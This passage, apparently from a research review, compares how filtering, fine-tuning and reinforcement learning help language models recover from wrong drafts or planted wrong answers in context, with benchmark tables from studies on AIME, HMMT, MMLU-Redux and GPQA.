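Filtering recovered most or all of the loss here, while revising recovered a third or less. A model has to read a draft before revising it, and reading the draft can mislead it. Filtering starts from a plan that the draft could not influence.

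Filtering is less reliable than it appears from this table. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-32B scored 39.1% with a filtered draft and 70.6% with none. Since each draft needs at least one extra run of the model, filtering is worthwhile only where it gives better results than using no draft. It did for Nemotron-32B on the 2025 HMMT, raising the score from 80.4% with no draft to 92.0%.

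### Training on contexts that contain errors

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error, using 40,000 examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. After a wrong draft, the target text contained a check that found the error, followed by a solution written without the draft. After a correct draft, it contained a check and then the draft's answer. Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling doesn't apply here because the target text suited the context.

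| Test | No draft, before | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

The fine-tuned model recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the first test, but only 6% to 22% on the others. It also lost 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. On three of the four tests, it did worse with a correct draft than the original model did with none.

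Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often the drafts are right. If they are right as often as the original model's own unaided answers, fine-tuning leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged on AIME 2024, at 46%, and lowers it by 7 to 14 points on the other three tests. Given these drafts, both the original and fine-tuned models would do worse than the original model does without a draft. Each test has only 10 to 21 problems, but the loss in accuracy with correct drafts is similar on all four.

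Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output more directly. The model writes a complete answer and receives a reward if the result is correct, instead of learning to reproduce the next word of a human text. Sinha and colleagues trace the use of this method against exposure bias to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues. R1 learned to reason this way, which may explain why it recovers so well from planted errors. But when Cheng and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-20B only for correct final answers, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose by just 1.9 to 5.0 points. They suggest this reward doesn't specifically teach a model to start again after finding an error.

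Nam and colleagues combined the two ideas by planting wrong answers in the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. They trained small models on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on that kind of question and two other kinds. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests. For every column but the first, they planted the same wrong reply three times.

| Model and type of question | No mistakes, untrained | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
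|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, logical | 42.6 | 22.2 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logical | 55.1 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, logical | 67.9 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, social | 39.8 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 61.0 | 42.6 | 46.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 62.2 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 65.2 |

On questions about social situations, training with planted errors restored all of the lost accuracy. On logical and scientific questions, it did so only for Gemma. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing. In most cases, the training did little harm to accuracy in conversations without planted errors. On the first attempt at a GPQA question, Qwen3-4B scored 45.5% after this training, compared with 46.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.3%, compared with 29.8%, and Gemma scored 14.1%, compared with 20.7%.

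Gemma may have learned to treat any earlier answer as wrong. After training with planted errors, it scored 33.8% on GPQA when the conversation contained a wrong answer and 14.1% when it didn't. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three options would score 33%. If Gemma does this, it would also reject correct earlier answers.
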